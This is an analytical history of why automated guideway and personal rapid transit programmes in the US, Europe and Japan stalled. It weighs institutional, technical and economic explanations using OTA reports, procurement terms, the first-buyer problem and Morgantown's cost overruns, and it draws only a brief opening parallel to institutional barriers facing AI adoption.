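# Why Ambitious Automation Programmes Fail Institutionally, and What This Implies for AI

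## The automated transit programmes and how they ended

Automated guideway transit (AGT) is public transport by driverless vehicles that run on their own track. Its most familiar form is the shuttle between airport terminals. In the 1960s and 1970s, engineers and governments in North America, Europe and Japan wanted to build networks of small automatic cars across whole cities, convenient enough to win people away from driving. They commissioned studies and built test tracks. In the 1990s, American agencies tried twice more, first with small automatic cars for the suburbs of Chicago and also with ordinary cars that would drive themselves in special motorway lanes. Very little of this work led to a system that carried the public through a city.

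People who took part in the programmes disagree about why they ended. Some blame institutions, citing purchasing rules, election timetables, and agencies with older systems to protect. Others think the systems were poor value or never worked well enough, and that cancelling them was correct. The answer matters beyond transport because advanced AI also has to get past purchasing offices, regulators and standards bodies before many organisations can use it. The transit programmes are a well-documented case of a technology that stopped when it reached such bodies.

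### Guideway, headway and siding

Donn Fichter, a graduate student in Chicago, began sketching a city network of automatic one-person cars in 1953 and published the design in 1964. Bill Gourgey, in Popular Science's *Robotaxis almost happened in 1964*, compares it to a lift laid on its side. Also in 1964, Congress passed the Urban Mass Transportation Act, which ordered a study of new kinds of urban transport. The Urban Mass Transportation Administration (UMTA) became the federal agency that paid for both transit research and cities' purchases of buses and trains. In 1968 President Johnson sent Congress a summary of the first federal studies. Its author, William Merritt, later recalled in *Reflections on the New Systems Study Project* that it made "personal rapid transit" (PRT) a common term for small cars that carry one party non-stop from origin to destination.

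All these vehicles run on a guideway, a dedicated track or beam that usually stands on columns above the street. It is the expensive part. In the Office of Technology Assessment's *Automated Guideway Transit* (1975), a study that the Senate had requested, analysts put the guideway at 50 to 70 percent of the cost of an installation. (The office, OTA for short, advised the US Congress on technology.)

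Headway is the time between one vehicle and the next passing the same point, and it fixes how many people a line can move:

passengers per hour = (3,600 ÷ headway in seconds) × passengers per vehicle

A line running 20-passenger vehicles 15 seconds apart carries at most 4,800 people an hour in one direction. Small cars need to run much closer together. OTA calculated that moving 2,500 people an hour in cars carrying 1.4 people each, the typical occupancy of a private car, takes about 1,800 vehicles, or one every two seconds.

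Such headways require off-line stations, which sit on sidings so that through traffic can pass while a vehicle loads. Edward Haltom, a Dallas contractor who was trying to build a monorail in 1953, found that with stations on the main line, each vehicle had to leave room for the one ahead to stop. Only 20 to 40 vehicles or trains could pass in an hour, so each had to hold a hundred people or more, and the guideway became too costly and too ugly to build. With off-line stations, headways can be shorter, vehicles smaller and the guideway lighter, but the vehicles are harder to control. Transit engineers had traditionally required that a vehicle be able to stop even if the one in front stopped instantly, and a system with headways of a fraction of a second cannot meet that rule.

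OTA divided AGT into three classes, and UMTA reported in *UMTA Transcript (Volume I, No. 5)* (1975) that the terms had become standard.

- Shuttle-loop transit runs back and forth or round a loop, with little or no switching between tracks and at least a minute between vehicles. The Tampa airport shuttle, with 100-passenger vehicles, is an example.
- Group rapid transit uses vehicles for about 10 to 50 people, headways of 3 to 60 seconds and branching routes, often with off-line stations. OTA's two American cases were AIRTRANS, at Dallas/Fort Worth Airport, and the line that links the campuses of West Virginia University in Morgantown.
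- Personal rapid transit carries one to six people who choose to travel together, at headways of three seconds or less. In 1975 it existed only on test tracks, all of them abroad.

Some names in the older literature are misleading. Morgantown's system has "personal rapid transit" in its official title but does not meet OTA's definition of the term. UMTA also ran a project called High Performance Personal Rapid Transit, whose vehicles held 12 people. It was later renamed, more accurately, Advanced Group Rapid Transit. This project was separate from the high-capacity PRT programme, which planned for much smaller cars at headways of half a second to one second.

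### The tally in 1975

*Assessment of AGT Research and Development*, the fourth chapter of OTA's 1975 report, reports that the US federal government had spent $95 million on developing AGT, $64 million of it at Morgantown, and that manufacturers had spent about $100 million of their own. After seven years, no AGT system was in revenue service in an urban setting. OTA traced much of the trouble to a gap between UMTA's research programme and its purchasing grants.

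The sums were modest compared with the $113 million the government had spent over four years on closing down the cancelled American supersonic airliner programme. They are also slightly uncertain. The private figure relies on manufacturers' reports, and one OTA expert panel's own total of about $95 million includes a $7.6 million grant towards buying AIRTRANS, which is not research money in the ordinary sense.

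The finding was specifically about urban systems. Nine shuttle-loop systems were running in American airports, amusement parks and fairgrounds, and together they had carried roughly 200 million passengers with one serious accident. AIRTRANS had opened in January 1974 with 13 miles of guideway and 55 stations. Morgantown opened later in 1975 and, according to Popular Science, has since provided more than 100 million trips. Airports and theme parks were buying AGT, while cities studied it and held back. In *Impact of Advanced Group Rapid Transit Technology* (1980), OTA counted about 20 American systems, nearly all still in airports, zoos and amusement parks.

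### Eight programmes

*Some Lessons from the History of Personal Rapid Transit (PRT)*, by the engineer J. Edward Anderson (1996), is the fullest account of the PRT programmes and the source of several of the reasons below. Each programme's dates run from the start of organised work to the decision that ended it.

| Programme | Country | Dates | Stage reached | Reason given for ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
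| Cabtrack | Britain | 1967–1972 | One-fifth-scale model on a track | A new minister refused to extend it, as Anderson heard |
| CVS (Computer-controlled Vehicle System) | Japan | 1968–1978 | Full-scale test track, 4.8 km, 60 vehicles | Transport ministry refused a licence over short headways; Anderson blames a bulky guideway |
| Cabinentaxi | West Germany | 1970–1980 | Full-scale test track; Hamburg line planned | Federal spending cuts |
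| Aramis | France | 1970–1987 | Full-scale test tracks in and near Paris | Participants disagreed: cost, complexity, no agreed route |
| Morgantown | United States | 1970 to now | In daily service since 1975 | Still runs; cost overruns deterred repeat orders |
| High-capacity PRT | United States | 1972–1974 | Designs, simulations, one-tenth-scale model | UMTA moved the money to general research; Anderson blames lobbying |
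| PRT 2000 | United States (Chicago) | 1990 to about 1999 | Full-scale test track | Rising cost estimates; no order for a line |
| Automated highway | United States | 1991 to about 1998 | Public demonstration near San Diego, 1997 | Transportation department turned to nearer-term driver aids |

The last column should be read with some caution, because Anderson had a stake in PRT. He was a professor of mechanical engineering at the University of Minnesota who chaired the international PRT conferences of the 1970s, began designing a PRT system in 1981 and formed a company to develop it. Chicago's transit authority chose his design for PRT 2000 in 1993. He also had an interest in the high-capacity programme, since an UMTA manager had told him that his university group would have a part in it. He is open about all this and calls himself "a participant, not a social historian". But he wrote in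 1996, when the Chicago project was still alive and his firm's future depended on it, so he had a commercial reason to conclude, as he did, that PRT stalled for reasons that had little to do with its feasibility or usefulness.

OTA is a less independent check on Anderson than it looks, because he sat on its economics panel in 1975 and on its advisory panel for the 1980 study. Employees of LTV, Rohr and Otis, all of which were building AGT systems, also sat on the 1975 panels, and Merritt, who had written the 1968 summary, chaired the panel on foreign developments. When Anderson and OTA agree, their agreement partly reflects the views of the same people. Still, OTA chose its experts for their divergent views and did not simply advocate for PRT. It called the maintenance costs in proponents' estimates unrealistically low.

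In February 1968 a junior transport minister told Parliament that his department was discussing a study of "fully-automatic tracked cabs" (Hansard, 1968), which fits Anderson's dates for the start of Cabtrack. Anderson's account of its end is weaker. He had it second-hand, and he links the minister's decision in early 1972 to a new election, although Britain had last held a general election in June 1970. Curators at the British Film Institute, in notes to a promotional film, the BFI's *Cabtrack The Direct Auto-control Personal Taxi Service*, point instead to public scepticism. For CVS, Anderson lists the guideway's size and cost, poor grip in wet and icy weather, a rough ride and badly planned stations, but he does not mention the licence refusal. Both accounts could be true, but a reader with only one of them would attribute the end of CVS to either bad engineering or regulation alone.

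### Telling the kinds of failure apart

*Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit*, the third chapter of OTA's 1975 report, sorts the difficulties into institutional, technical, economic and social ones. The social ones include elevated tracks that spoil the view and passengers who feel unsafe with no staff aboard. Objections like these end a programme by keeping riders away, adding to the cost or losing political support, so the institutional, technical and economic categories are enough to explain why programmes ended.

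A technical failure is one in which the system did not work reliably enough for public service and more development would not have fixed it. An economic failure is one in which the system works, but the same money would have done more good elsewhere. Institutional failure covers the remaining cases, in which rules, incentives or relations among the bodies involved end a programme although the technology works or could be made to work. This last label is easy to apply too freely, because some official decides every cancellation, and to people inside the project, stopping a bad investment looks much like stopping a good one.

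A working prototype is evidence against technical failure, but only at the scale at which it ran. By 1975 Cabinentaxi had carried passengers at one-second headways, but with five cars, under manual supervision, on a track a little over a kilometre long. CVS was aiming for one-second headways and had reached six. According to OTA, the hardest PRT problems were those of the whole network, namely dependable service on a crowded guideway and software to manage thousands of cars at once. A short track with a few dozen vehicles cannot show whether these problems can be solved. The PRT line that opened at Heathrow Airport in 2011 doesn't show this either, as it has only 21 vehicles, though it does show that the basic technology can serve the public. Gourgey's claim that the necessary automation did not exist in the 1970s may be right about a dense city network, but it is wrong about automatic vehicles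 in general, since his own article describes Morgantown running since 1975.

The test for economic failure is whether a cost estimate holds once the system is built. The two group rapid transit systems did badly on this test. AIRTRANS was projected to cost $35 million and ended up costing more than $53 million. West Virginia University estimated Morgantown at $18 million in 1970, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory raised that to $37 million in 1971, and by 1975 the cost had reached $64 million for half the intended system. But cost overruns can also have institutional causes. OTA attributed part of Morgantown's cost to unrealistic deadlines and design criteria.

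Nobody tested PRT's estimates in operation. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US Air Force that had taken up PRT, proposed 64,000 cars for Los Angeles at $10,000 each. Manufacturers told another consultant that the onboard control equipment alone would cost well over that. In Britain, *Economic Assessment of Cabtrack in Central London* (Mitchell, 1972) estimated that the most worthwhile network would cost £47 million to £67 million, with a social return of 9 to 12 percent if cabs carried 1.5 passengers on average and 17 to 22 percent if they carried 2.35. Mitchell worked at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, which was also developing Cabtrack. The return depended heavily on how many people would share a cab, and nobody ever ran one to find out.

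The strongest evidence that a programme failed for institutional reasons is the adoption of the same technology under other arrangements, but this is also the least common kind of evidence. Westinghouse offers a partial case. From 1963 it developed an automated line, the Transit Expressway, in the Pittsburgh area, with federal money covering two-thirds of the first grant project. It then built on that work to supply the Tampa and Seattle-Tacoma airports, while the plan for a public line in Pittsburgh ran into local opposition and was still in doubt in 1975. This does not prove that city politics stopped a sound technology, because an airport is also a different market, with one owner, passengers who have nowhere else to go, no fares to collect and less worry about vandalism. A fairer comparison would be between cities that bought automated systems and cities that did not. This became possible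 in the early 1980s, when Lille opened a driverless metro built by Matra, the firm behind Aramis.

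## Procurement rules that paid for prototypes but not for purchases

An airport could pay for an automated shuttle out of airline fees and parking charges, but an American city usually needed a federal grant. UMTA's grant rules made it nearly impossible for cities to buy the systems its own research office was paying firms to invent.

In 1966 Congress amended the Urban Mass Transportation Act to require a programme of research, development and demonstration of new systems. Henderson, Howell and colleagues, in *Report of the Panel on Current Developments in the United States*, call that amendment a major incentive for American work on automated guideway transit (AGT). By 1968 federal planners had concluded that no local transit agency had the money, skill or interest to run such a programme, and that companies would not invest much without a visible market. They wanted the federal government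 to be a "catalyst" that paid for development and then encouraged states and cities to use the results.

UMTA paid to develop systems it would never run, and hundreds of local bodies would have to buy them. OTA's *Assessment of AGT Research and Development* contrasts this with defence and space, where the government that pays for the research also buys the hardware.

### From test track to city street

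In 1975, OTA worked out the steps by which a new system might get from a research contract to a federally funded purchase. The steps follow, with what UMTA was doing about each at the time.

1. A manufacturer builds a prototype under a research contract and runs it on a test track. UMTA paid for this.
2. A city runs a small version with ordinary passengers, so that faults come to light and other cities can see the real costs. Morgantown came closest, but there UMTA was still developing the system while building it. It had no programme of city trials for systems that already worked.
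3. UMTA publishes criteria for how much testing, and what performance, make a system eligible for a capital grant. It had published none.
4. A city shows that the system is more cost-effective than the alternatives and applies for a grant. New systems entered this comparison at a disadvantage.
5. UMTA approves the grant and the city invites bids.

OTA estimated that the whole sequence would take two to four years and about $10 million for simple shuttles, eight to ten years and $150 million for group rapid transit, and ten to fifteen years and $250 million for PRT.

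The worst problem was that UMTA's staff reserved capital grants for "proven hardware" but would not say what counted as proof, so city officials who wanted to apply had no standard to meet. The only two exceptions were AIRTRANS, which served an airport, and the Pittsburgh line, which stalled after receiving money for land and engineering design. The missing criteria mattered a great deal for simple shuttles, which were already in daily use at airports but had no recognised way to qualify. They hardly mattered for PRT in 1975, since any sensible standard would have excluded a system that had run only on test tracks.

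New systems also fared badly in cost comparisons with buses and trains. A manufacturer had to recover its engineering and tooling costs from the first project or two, because it could not count on any more, and it might owe UMTA repayments as well. The first city to apply therefore faced the highest price the system would ever have, while bus and train manufacturers had recovered those costs decades earlier. Planners also had no accepted formula for valuing cleaner air or less congestion.

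UMTA's research policy widened the gap between prototypes and purchases. Its managers funded high-risk research and assumed that industry would pay for product improvement, so they moved on to more sophisticated systems and gave little attention to problems such as ice on the guideway and unreliable components. Research's share of UMTA's budget also fell from 5.4 percent in fiscal 1974 to an estimated 1.8 percent in 1975, while the total budget grew by nearly half. OTA doubted that more research money would help much unless someone found a way to apply the results.

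The grants officials had reasons to be cautious. They had seen the overruns at Morgantown and the troubles of BART, the San Francisco area's partly automated railway. AIRTRANS, which they had helped to fund, needed about 120 maintenance workers after 16 months of operation, though its builder had planned for 90. The airport also kept buses on standby and called them out five times in the first three months of 1975. OTA called the grants office's reluctance understandable, but criticised UMTA for having no procedure by which a better system could have overcome it.

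### What the contracts cost the manufacturers

In 1972 Ford, Bendix, Rohr and Otis showed automated systems at Transpo 72, a transport exposition at Dulles Airport. UMTA gave each company a contract and agreed to reimburse its costs up to $1.5 million. All four exceeded that limit, by reported amounts of $1 million to more than $2 million. On those figures, each company paid at least 40 percent of the cost of its own exhibit, and the heaviest spender paid more than half.

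In *Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit*, OTA objected to the form of these contracts. They were meant to reimburse costs, but the ceiling turned them into fixed-price contracts, and the scope of work was almost open-ended. The same thing happened in UMTA's dual-mode programme, for vehicles that could run on a guideway and on ordinary streets. Three firms had ceilings of $500,000 each, and each spent between $600,000 and more than $2 million. UMTA cancelled the programme after its first phase, so the firms had nothing to sell.

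Other terms limited what a firm could earn if its system succeeded. The government could take title to any invention made under the contract. The firm might get a free licence, but could lose it if the invention went unused for three years. The firm could also have to license its older patents to competitors if the Secretary of Transportation decided that the public interest required the product. The government owned the recorded information produced under the contract and could publish company data used in the work. Where officials expected a large commercial market, they could ask the firm for up to half the development cost. They could then claim up to 5 percent of later sales, and up to a third of the firm's licensing income, until the government recovered its money.

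Most of these terms are defensible individually. The public has some claim on an invention it paid for, and firms owed repayment only if they made sales. But OTA pointed out that a company could spend more than UMTA did and still give up nearly all its proprietary rights. Companies can accept that more easily when the agency that funds the research then places a large order.

The contract terms probably discouraged some work, but they did not stop firms from investing. Westinghouse put about $35 million of its own money into developing the Transit Expressway further. LTV won the AIRTRANS contract by competitive bidding, without a federal development contract. After Transpo, Ford built its own test track and sold systems to a shopping centre in Dearborn, Michigan, and to the airport at Hartford, Connecticut. Rohr and Otis also continued, and only Bendix withdrew from the market. When OTA asked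 manufacturers about their plans, most said they were unsure there would be customers, and most of those that had invested were reluctant to put in more until they knew. Uncertainty about demand fits their behaviour better than the complaints about patents, which partly reflect the interests of the contractors on OTA's panels.

### The first-buyer problem

Even cities that believed in the technology had a reason to hold back. Suppose ten cities would each gain 20 units of money from a mature system, but the first to build one bears an extra cost of 30 because it pays for the tooling and suffers faults and delays that later buyers avoid. The first city would then lose 10 overall.

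total gain = (10 × 20) − 30 = 170

gain to the first city = 20 − 30 = −10

The first city to buy the system loses 10, while each of the other nine gains 20. Every city would therefore rather wait for another to buy first, so none buys it, and together they miss out on a net gain of 170. To start the process, someone has to cover the first city's loss.

There are several ways to do that, but American rules got in the way of most of them. The federal government could make a grant of slightly more than 10. UMTA's insistence on proven hardware ruled that out, and a cost-effectiveness test applied to one city at a time would count the loss of 10 but not the gain of 170. The other nine cities could contribute a little over 1 each. Large transit operators in the United States and Canada formed a joint research body, the Transit Development Corporation, in 1972. But the Department of Transportation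 ruled that the corporation could not receive research grants without competition, and it struggled to pay for its main activities. The manufacturer could also absorb the 30 and recover it by adding 3 to the price of each of ten systems. It would have to believe that the nine later orders would come, and that a rival using its published data would not win them.

The example also assumes that everybody knows a mature system is worth 20. Suppose instead that nobody will know whether the system works until the first city has tried it, and that the other cities will buy it only if it does. If the chance of success is 50 percent, the expected total gain is (0.5 × 200) − 30 = 70, so the experiment is still worthwhile, although the first city can expect to lose 20. If the chance is below 15 percent, the expected total is negative and all ten cities are right to do nothing. An outside observer would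 see ten cities waiting in either case, and so could not tell whether they were right to wait.

### Cities that wanted to be second

American officials behaved much as one would expect from the example. The Office of Technology Assessment found in 1980 that neither transit operators nor local politicians were keen to offer their communities as test sites unless the federal government covered the financial risk of failure.

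The European Commission later funded the EDICT project (European Demonstration of Innovative City Transport), which brought together 16 organisations from seven countries between 2002 and 2004. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, they evaluated PRT for Cardiff, Eindhoven, Huddinge near Stockholm, and Ciampino near Rome, and seven more "follower" cities took part. They used ULTra, a British system with a test track in Cardiff, as their model.

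Tegnér, Hunhammar and colleagues (2007), some of whom had helped to produce the results, report in *PRT in Sweden* that a 12-kilometre network in Huddinge would attract three times as many public transport trips as the existing bus and bring a net benefit to society. Yet no public authority anywhere had committed to installing PRT. EDICT's final demonstration report attributes this to risk. The system might not perform as promised, or might cost more and take longer than its designers claimed. Whoever had approved it would also face serious political risks, because any failure would be highly visible. The report predicted that once one PRT system was running successfully in public, a very large number of towns would want their own.

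*Personal Rapid Transport at Vectus, Ltd* (Edelman, 2010), a case study of a PRT supplier, reports that none of the four cities had built anything by July 2009. It describes the same pattern in American studies of PRT for the area around Seattle's airport, for Cincinnati and for New Jersey. Each study reported substantial benefits, but planners rejected PRT in all three cases because nobody had proved it in service. The consultants in New Jersey advised the state to wait for others to develop and demonstrate it. That is sound advice for one state, but if every state follows it, nobody will demonstrate PRT.

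Ken Halverson, finance chief of Taxi 2000, a Minnesota firm selling a PRT design that derives from Anderson's work, says in MPR News' *Postcard from Minneapolis* that "40 or 50 cities" had told the firm they would love to be second. He compares this to a game of chicken, which slightly understates the trouble. In a game of chicken, a player who is sure that nobody else will give way does better by giving way. In the example above, the first city loses even if it is certain that no other city will ever start. Halverson's figure is also weak evidence of demand, because saying that one would love to be second commits an official to nothing and is a polite way to turn a salesman down.

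Other evidence points to expense. The Swedish government's institute for transport analysis reviewed preliminary PRT studies by Swedish municipalities, most of them from the 1990s, and found that work had regularly stopped once the size of the initial cost became apparent. That pattern could reflect a first-buyer problem or a system that was simply too expensive. Gothenburg's decision is harder to explain by cost. A study there concluded that for the price of a light rail loop with 11 stations, the city could have PRT with 50 stations and 70 percent more passengers, but the city built the loop. Its decision shows either a preference for the familiar or a reasonable distrust of forecasts for a system that nobody had yet operated.

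Incumbents also had an interest in requiring "proven" systems. Anderson (1997), in *Why, After Decades, Has Personal Rapid Transit Not Yet Been Widely Accepted?*, complains that consultants told cities to consider only proven systems, which in practice meant the railways those consultants knew how to design. Anderson had a stake in PRT, but Tom Sorel, Minnesota's former transport commissioner, supports part of his account. Sorel told MPR News that backers of buses and light rail had strongly opposed PRT in the state, and that PRT fitted no "pot of money", whereas tax money was already set aside for buses and light rail.

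BAA, the airport company that owned Heathrow, finally became the first buyer. According to Edelman, it invested £7.5 million in ULTra's developer in 2005 and ended up with 37 percent of the shares and two board seats. BAA had thereby bought a claim on the gains from later sales. In the example, a first buyer who stands to lose 10 while nine others gain 180 needs only one-eighteenth of their gain to break even.

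Heathrow's line opened in 2011, but the rush of buyers that EDICT's researchers had predicted did not follow. Masdar City in Abu Dhabi and Suncheon in South Korea opened lines at around the same time, but both are short. Heathrow's owner planned to extend its line across the airport, then dropped the plan. In San José, California, studies found that PRT would beat shuttle buses and conventional people movers on both cost and service at the airport. But Laura Stuchinsky of the city's transport department told Government Technology that nobody had yet proved a system could handle the crowds from a high-speed rail station. Heathrow had shown that a small line could work, but San José needed evidence about a large one, so the first-buyer problem returned at a bigger scale. William Millar, a former president of the American Public Transportation Association, said in the same article that people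 had tried PRT in many forms and that it had found little market outside special circumstances. EDICT's prediction has failed as stated, which supports Millar's view, though no city has yet tested a large network.

### Better terms abroad

In 1975 OTA suggested that Congress look at how other governments handled the same problem. In *Major Problems in Automated Guideway Transit* it listed the terms that foreign developers commonly received.

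| | UMTA research contracts | Common terms abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Patents and data | Government could take title to new inventions and owned new data | Developer kept its rights; government waited at least 12 months before releasing data |
| Development cost | Firm paid up to half, plus anything above the ceiling | Government paid 50 to 80 percent of the estimated cost, with cash advances |
| Repayment | Share of sales and licence income, up to the amount the government had paid | Royalties on sales until the firm had repaid the advances with interest |
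| Poor sales | Firm bore the loss | Government guaranteed enough income to cover the shortfall from break-even |

Foreign developers paid interest on their advances, so their terms were not more generous in every respect. The large difference was the guarantee against poor sales. A manufacturer with that guarantee can offer the first city the price it would charge the tenth. In the example, it adds 3 to its price and the first city gains 17. If no other orders come, the government covers the missing 27.

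In Germany and Japan, the agencies that developed new systems were usually separate from those that built and ran transit lines, so urgent repairs to old systems did not use up the research budget. OTA noted that this separation also made developers lose touch with conditions in real cities. Eight Japanese companies worked on CVS with the industry ministry, the University of Tokyo and a trade association. In France a local government typically picked a supplier early and planned the line with it, which gave the supplier some assurance of a sale. But the choice could depend on influence, and without price competition the line might cost more. In 1973 Ontario set up a public company, the Urban Transportation Development Corporation, to develop, own, make and sell transit systems. It started with a working fund of $6 million and was meant to support itself from its earnings, so that it would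 not depend on annual budget votes. OTA proposed that Congress consider a similar corporation, or a consortium of government and industry.

None of these arrangements put PRT into a city. In 1980 the Office of Technology Assessment still found no PRT system in any city. West Germany's research ministry spent more than $200 million, in 2009 dollars, on Cabinentaxi before budget cuts ended the work. Edelman reports that by 2009 the only surviving installation was a two-station line at a hospital. Ontario's plan for a maglev demonstration line in Toronto collapsed when the German government withdrew its support from the manufacturer, Krauss-Maffei.

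Part of the explanation may be that a sales guarantee protects the manufacturer but not the mayor who has to answer for a public failure. A guarantee also lasts only as long as the ministry's budget, as the German cases show. But these governments had removed several of the obstacles that OTA blamed in the United States, and still no city bought PRT. The American purchasing rules therefore explain the absence of simple shuttles from American cities much better than the worldwide absence of PRT. UMTA could close the gap for shuttles once it chose to, and by 1980 it was paying ten cities to plan them under its Downtown People Mover programme.

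## Election deadlines and changes of government

UMTA's grant rules did not apply to Morgantown, because UMTA built the line itself with research money. But the Secretary of Transportation wanted it running before the presidential election of November 1972, and critics have blamed that deadline for the line's high cost and for the bad reputation automated transit then acquired. PRT's supporters have also blamed changes of government, which left programmes with officials who had no stake in them. Both complaints are partly right, but each explains less than the people who make it suggest.

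### How Morgantown got its line

Samy Elias, a professor of industrial engineering at West Virginia University, first proposed the system in 1967. The university's 17 buses took about an hour to move students between its three campuses through narrow, steep streets. Federal officials thought the proposal had little merit compared with the others they had received, and it did not proceed.

By 1969 the university had better connections. Its new president, James Harlow, was the brother of one of President Nixon's senior advisers. With help from Harley Staggers, the local congressman and chairman of the House commerce committee, a delegation met John Volpe, the new Secretary of Transportation, and shortly afterwards UMTA paid for a feasibility study. Volpe had his own reasons to support the project, because senators were complaining that transit research never produced anything they could point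 to. The main official source for these events and for the costs is a 1975 Congressional Research Service report, *Federal Research and Demonstrations in New Transit Technology*. It says the project's political advantages almost certainly attracted Volpe, but that he may also have seen a proposal that was further along than most.

The university compared three designs and chose the small cars of Alden Self-Transit Systems, a Massachusetts firm. In August 1970 the university asked UMTA for $13.5 million towards an $18 million system with six stations, 3.6 miles of guideway and 100 vehicles. It wanted to manage the work itself and warned that the cost figures were preliminary.

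UMTA took over the management instead. It cancelled Alden's contract and in September 1970 put the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), a NASA laboratory in California, in charge. Officials announced at the same time that the system would open by October 1972. JPL then chose Boeing to develop the vehicles and Bendix to develop the controls, while a third firm designed the guideway. According to Anderson, none of them had ever built anything like it, and JPL wanted to do the kind of systems analysis it did for spacecraft but had no time. JPL withdrew in July 1971 after disagreements with UMTA, and Boeing replaced it as manager little more than a year before the system was due to open.

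Because officials had fixed the opening date first, the contractors had to design and build at the same time. When Boeing started on the vehicles, the guideway design was final and much of the concrete was already in place. According to a 2025 history in Morgantown Magazine, the guideway's engineers did not know how much the cars would weigh, so they made it far stronger and more expensive than it needed to be. The firms also had no time to test components before manufacturing them, and they found many of the faults on site. On 24 October 1972, two weeks before the election, officials held the dedication with five cars. Guests could ride only from one station to the maintenance building.

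### What the deadline cost

The figures below come from the Congressional Research Service.

| Date | Figure | System | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1970 | University's estimate | 6 stations, 100 vehicles | $18.0 million |
| March 1971 | JPL's estimate | 6 stations, 100 vehicles | $37.4 million |
| August 1971 | Boeing's estimate | 3 stations | $27.4 million |
| February 1972 | Boeing's estimate | 3 stations, 5 vehicles | $36.9 million |
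| June 1973 | Actual cost | 3 stations, 5 vehicles | $40.4 million |
| Early 1973 | Ceiling, including later work | 3 stations, 45 vehicles | $64.3 million |

Critics usually describe this as a roughly fourfold overrun, which understates it, since $64.3 million bought only about half the system. The Advanced Transit Association's *Morgantown* page puts the final cost, with five stations, at $125 million plus land. That is about seven times the first estimate, for a system with one station fewer than the estimate covered, although part of the increase is due to general inflation in the 1970s.

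The dates in the table suggest that the election caused only some of the cost increase. JPL doubled the university's estimate in March 1971, before the rush had done much damage. The original estimate was wrong because the university had worked from a feasibility study rather than a specification. The cost of the three-station version rose by another $13 million while the contractors were racing to finish, but part of that rise came when firm bids replaced guesses.

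In 1974 UMTA gave Congress nine reasons for the overrun. Several concern the schedule, including lack of component testing, overtime, and a two-year timetable that experienced staff had warned was too tight. Others would have applied on any schedule. Nobody had understood how complex a driverless system would be. UMTA was trying to design both a system for Morgantown and one that would suit any American city. After a BART train failed to stop in 1972, UMTA ordered an expensive safety review and further design changes.

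Some observers told the Congressional Research Service that better scheduling and management might have saved about $10 million, an informed guess with no calculation behind it. If they were right, the rush and the mismanagement together account for about a fifth of the $46 million overrun, and the three-station line would still have cost three times the estimate for six stations. The guess fits a broader finding that automated vehicles cost far more than the dollar a pound, like cars, that planners had assumed in 1968. Morgantown's costs suggested $10 to $13 a pound, even after allowing for waste.

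### The bad name

Business Week reported the overruns in March 1974, and a month later the New York Times reported on its front page that engineers were coming to work out the cost of dynamiting the guideway. The 1971 contract allowed the university to request the system's removal if the system did not meet the intent of its specifications, and the university did not want half a system. Frank Herringer, UMTA's administrator since 1973, told a House subcommittee that if nobody could justify a $50 million extension, he would rather spend $7 million taking the line out. In June the House voted $6.3 million to finish the first phase, but the money was to pay for demolition if UMTA and the university did not agree on a second phase by mid-September. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, who chaired the Senate hearing on the budget, opposed the time limit, and Congress dropped it in August. The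 following spring UMTA and the university settled on five stations.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Assessment of AGT Research and Development* reported in 1975 that bad publicity about Morgantown, BART and AIRTRANS had made potential buyers wait and see. Anderson goes further, saying that Morgantown's cost discouraged the PRT industry worldwide. Analysts at the Congressional Research Service worried that UMTA would become so afraid of another Morgantown that it would only do studies and never build anything.

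The timing is evidence against the stronger version of this claim. *A Brief History of UMTA's Downtown People Mover Program* notes that no city had ordered any of the four systems shown at Transpo 72 in the 18 months after the exposition. That period ended in late 1973, several months before the national press began criticising Morgantown. A few newspapers had already reported the rising cost, so Morgantown may have deterred some cities earlier, but most were holding back anyway. Morgantown also helped PRT later. Anderson says its record of continuous operation was important in persuading the head of Chicago's regional transport authority to propose a new PRT programme in 1990.

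### Fifty years of service

The line opened to the public on 3 October 1975 with three stations. It closed for about a year while builders extended it, and reopened with five stations in July 1979. Jim Hatcher, who worked there for three decades and kept the performance statistics, told Morgantown Magazine that the system was usually available for more than 98.5 percent of its scheduled hours. Availability fell in the mid-1990s, and in 1996 he oversaw an emergency move of the control software to a new platform. In 2018 the university replaced the original control wiring with a wireless system. By 2025 the line carried about 12,000 passengers a day during the school year, availability was again close to 99 percent, and staff were renovating the stations.

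It has aged, though. Next Metro's *Back to the Future* (2026) gives a first-hand account of a very rough ride, with visible steps where sections of guideway meet. The article also questions whether the non-stop service was ever worth having there, because all five stations are on one line. A train that stopped at every station on a smoother track might be just as fast and carry more people.

Ridership also fell far short of the forecast. In 1974 Harlow told senators that a six-station system would carry 14 million passengers a year and pay for itself. Popular Science counts about 100 million trips, or about 2 million a year. One missing station cannot account for a gap that size. The line's long service shows that the vehicles worked, but its ridership is poor evidence that the investment was sound.

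### High-capacity PRT, 1972–1974

While Boeing was rushing to finish Morgantown, White House officials were planning something much closer to true PRT, modelled on the Aerospace Corporation's design. The corporation's engineers had simulated networks of thousands of cars travelling at 60 miles an hour with headways as short as a sixth of a second. In January 1972 Nixon announced a programme to develop high-capacity PRT. He told Congress that a country able to send three men to the moon should be able to move 200,000 people three miles to work.

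Anderson gives the fullest account of what followed.

1. The White House directed UMTA to spend $20 million of its own funds on the programme, and UMTA ignored the request.
2. The White House science office asked NASA to prepare a plan instead. By the autumn of 1972 the Department of Transportation had agreed to co-operate.
3. Nixon won re-election in November and replaced his appointees. NASA's plan stalled inside UMTA.
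4. In March 1973 Herringer announced UMTA's own programme. He told a House committee that such a system could match a rapid rail line's capacity for about a quarter of the capital cost.
5. By August 1974 UMTA had a request for bids and a press release ready. A new head of research and development then moved the money into a more general technology programme.

Turnover among officials clearly did some harm, but it only partly explains why the programme ended. Anderson says that the officials who took over UMTA in 1969 had no commitment to the previous administration's studies and considered none of the many proposals that came in. The replacement of officials in late 1972 ended NASA's part, but the new administrator revived the idea within five months, so this change of staff only delayed it. When the programme ended, the official who moved the money was new, but Herringer was still in charge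 and had to accept the decision.

Anderson blames lobbying. In his 1996 paper he says that groups afraid of losing out had put heavy pressure on UMTA, and in 1997 he identifies them as the suppliers and planners of conventional rail. He names no lobbyist and describes no meeting. Charles Broxmeyer, a manager in UMTA's research office, was furious about the decision and showed Anderson the unissued press release. This is good evidence that a programme was ready, but it does not show why it stopped. Anderson also writes that rail's promoters persuaded Congress to remove the competition. That is hard to reconcile with the Senate's actions in September 1974, when the leaders of its transport budget subcommittee asked for a deeper study of PRT, citing cities' growing interest in it.

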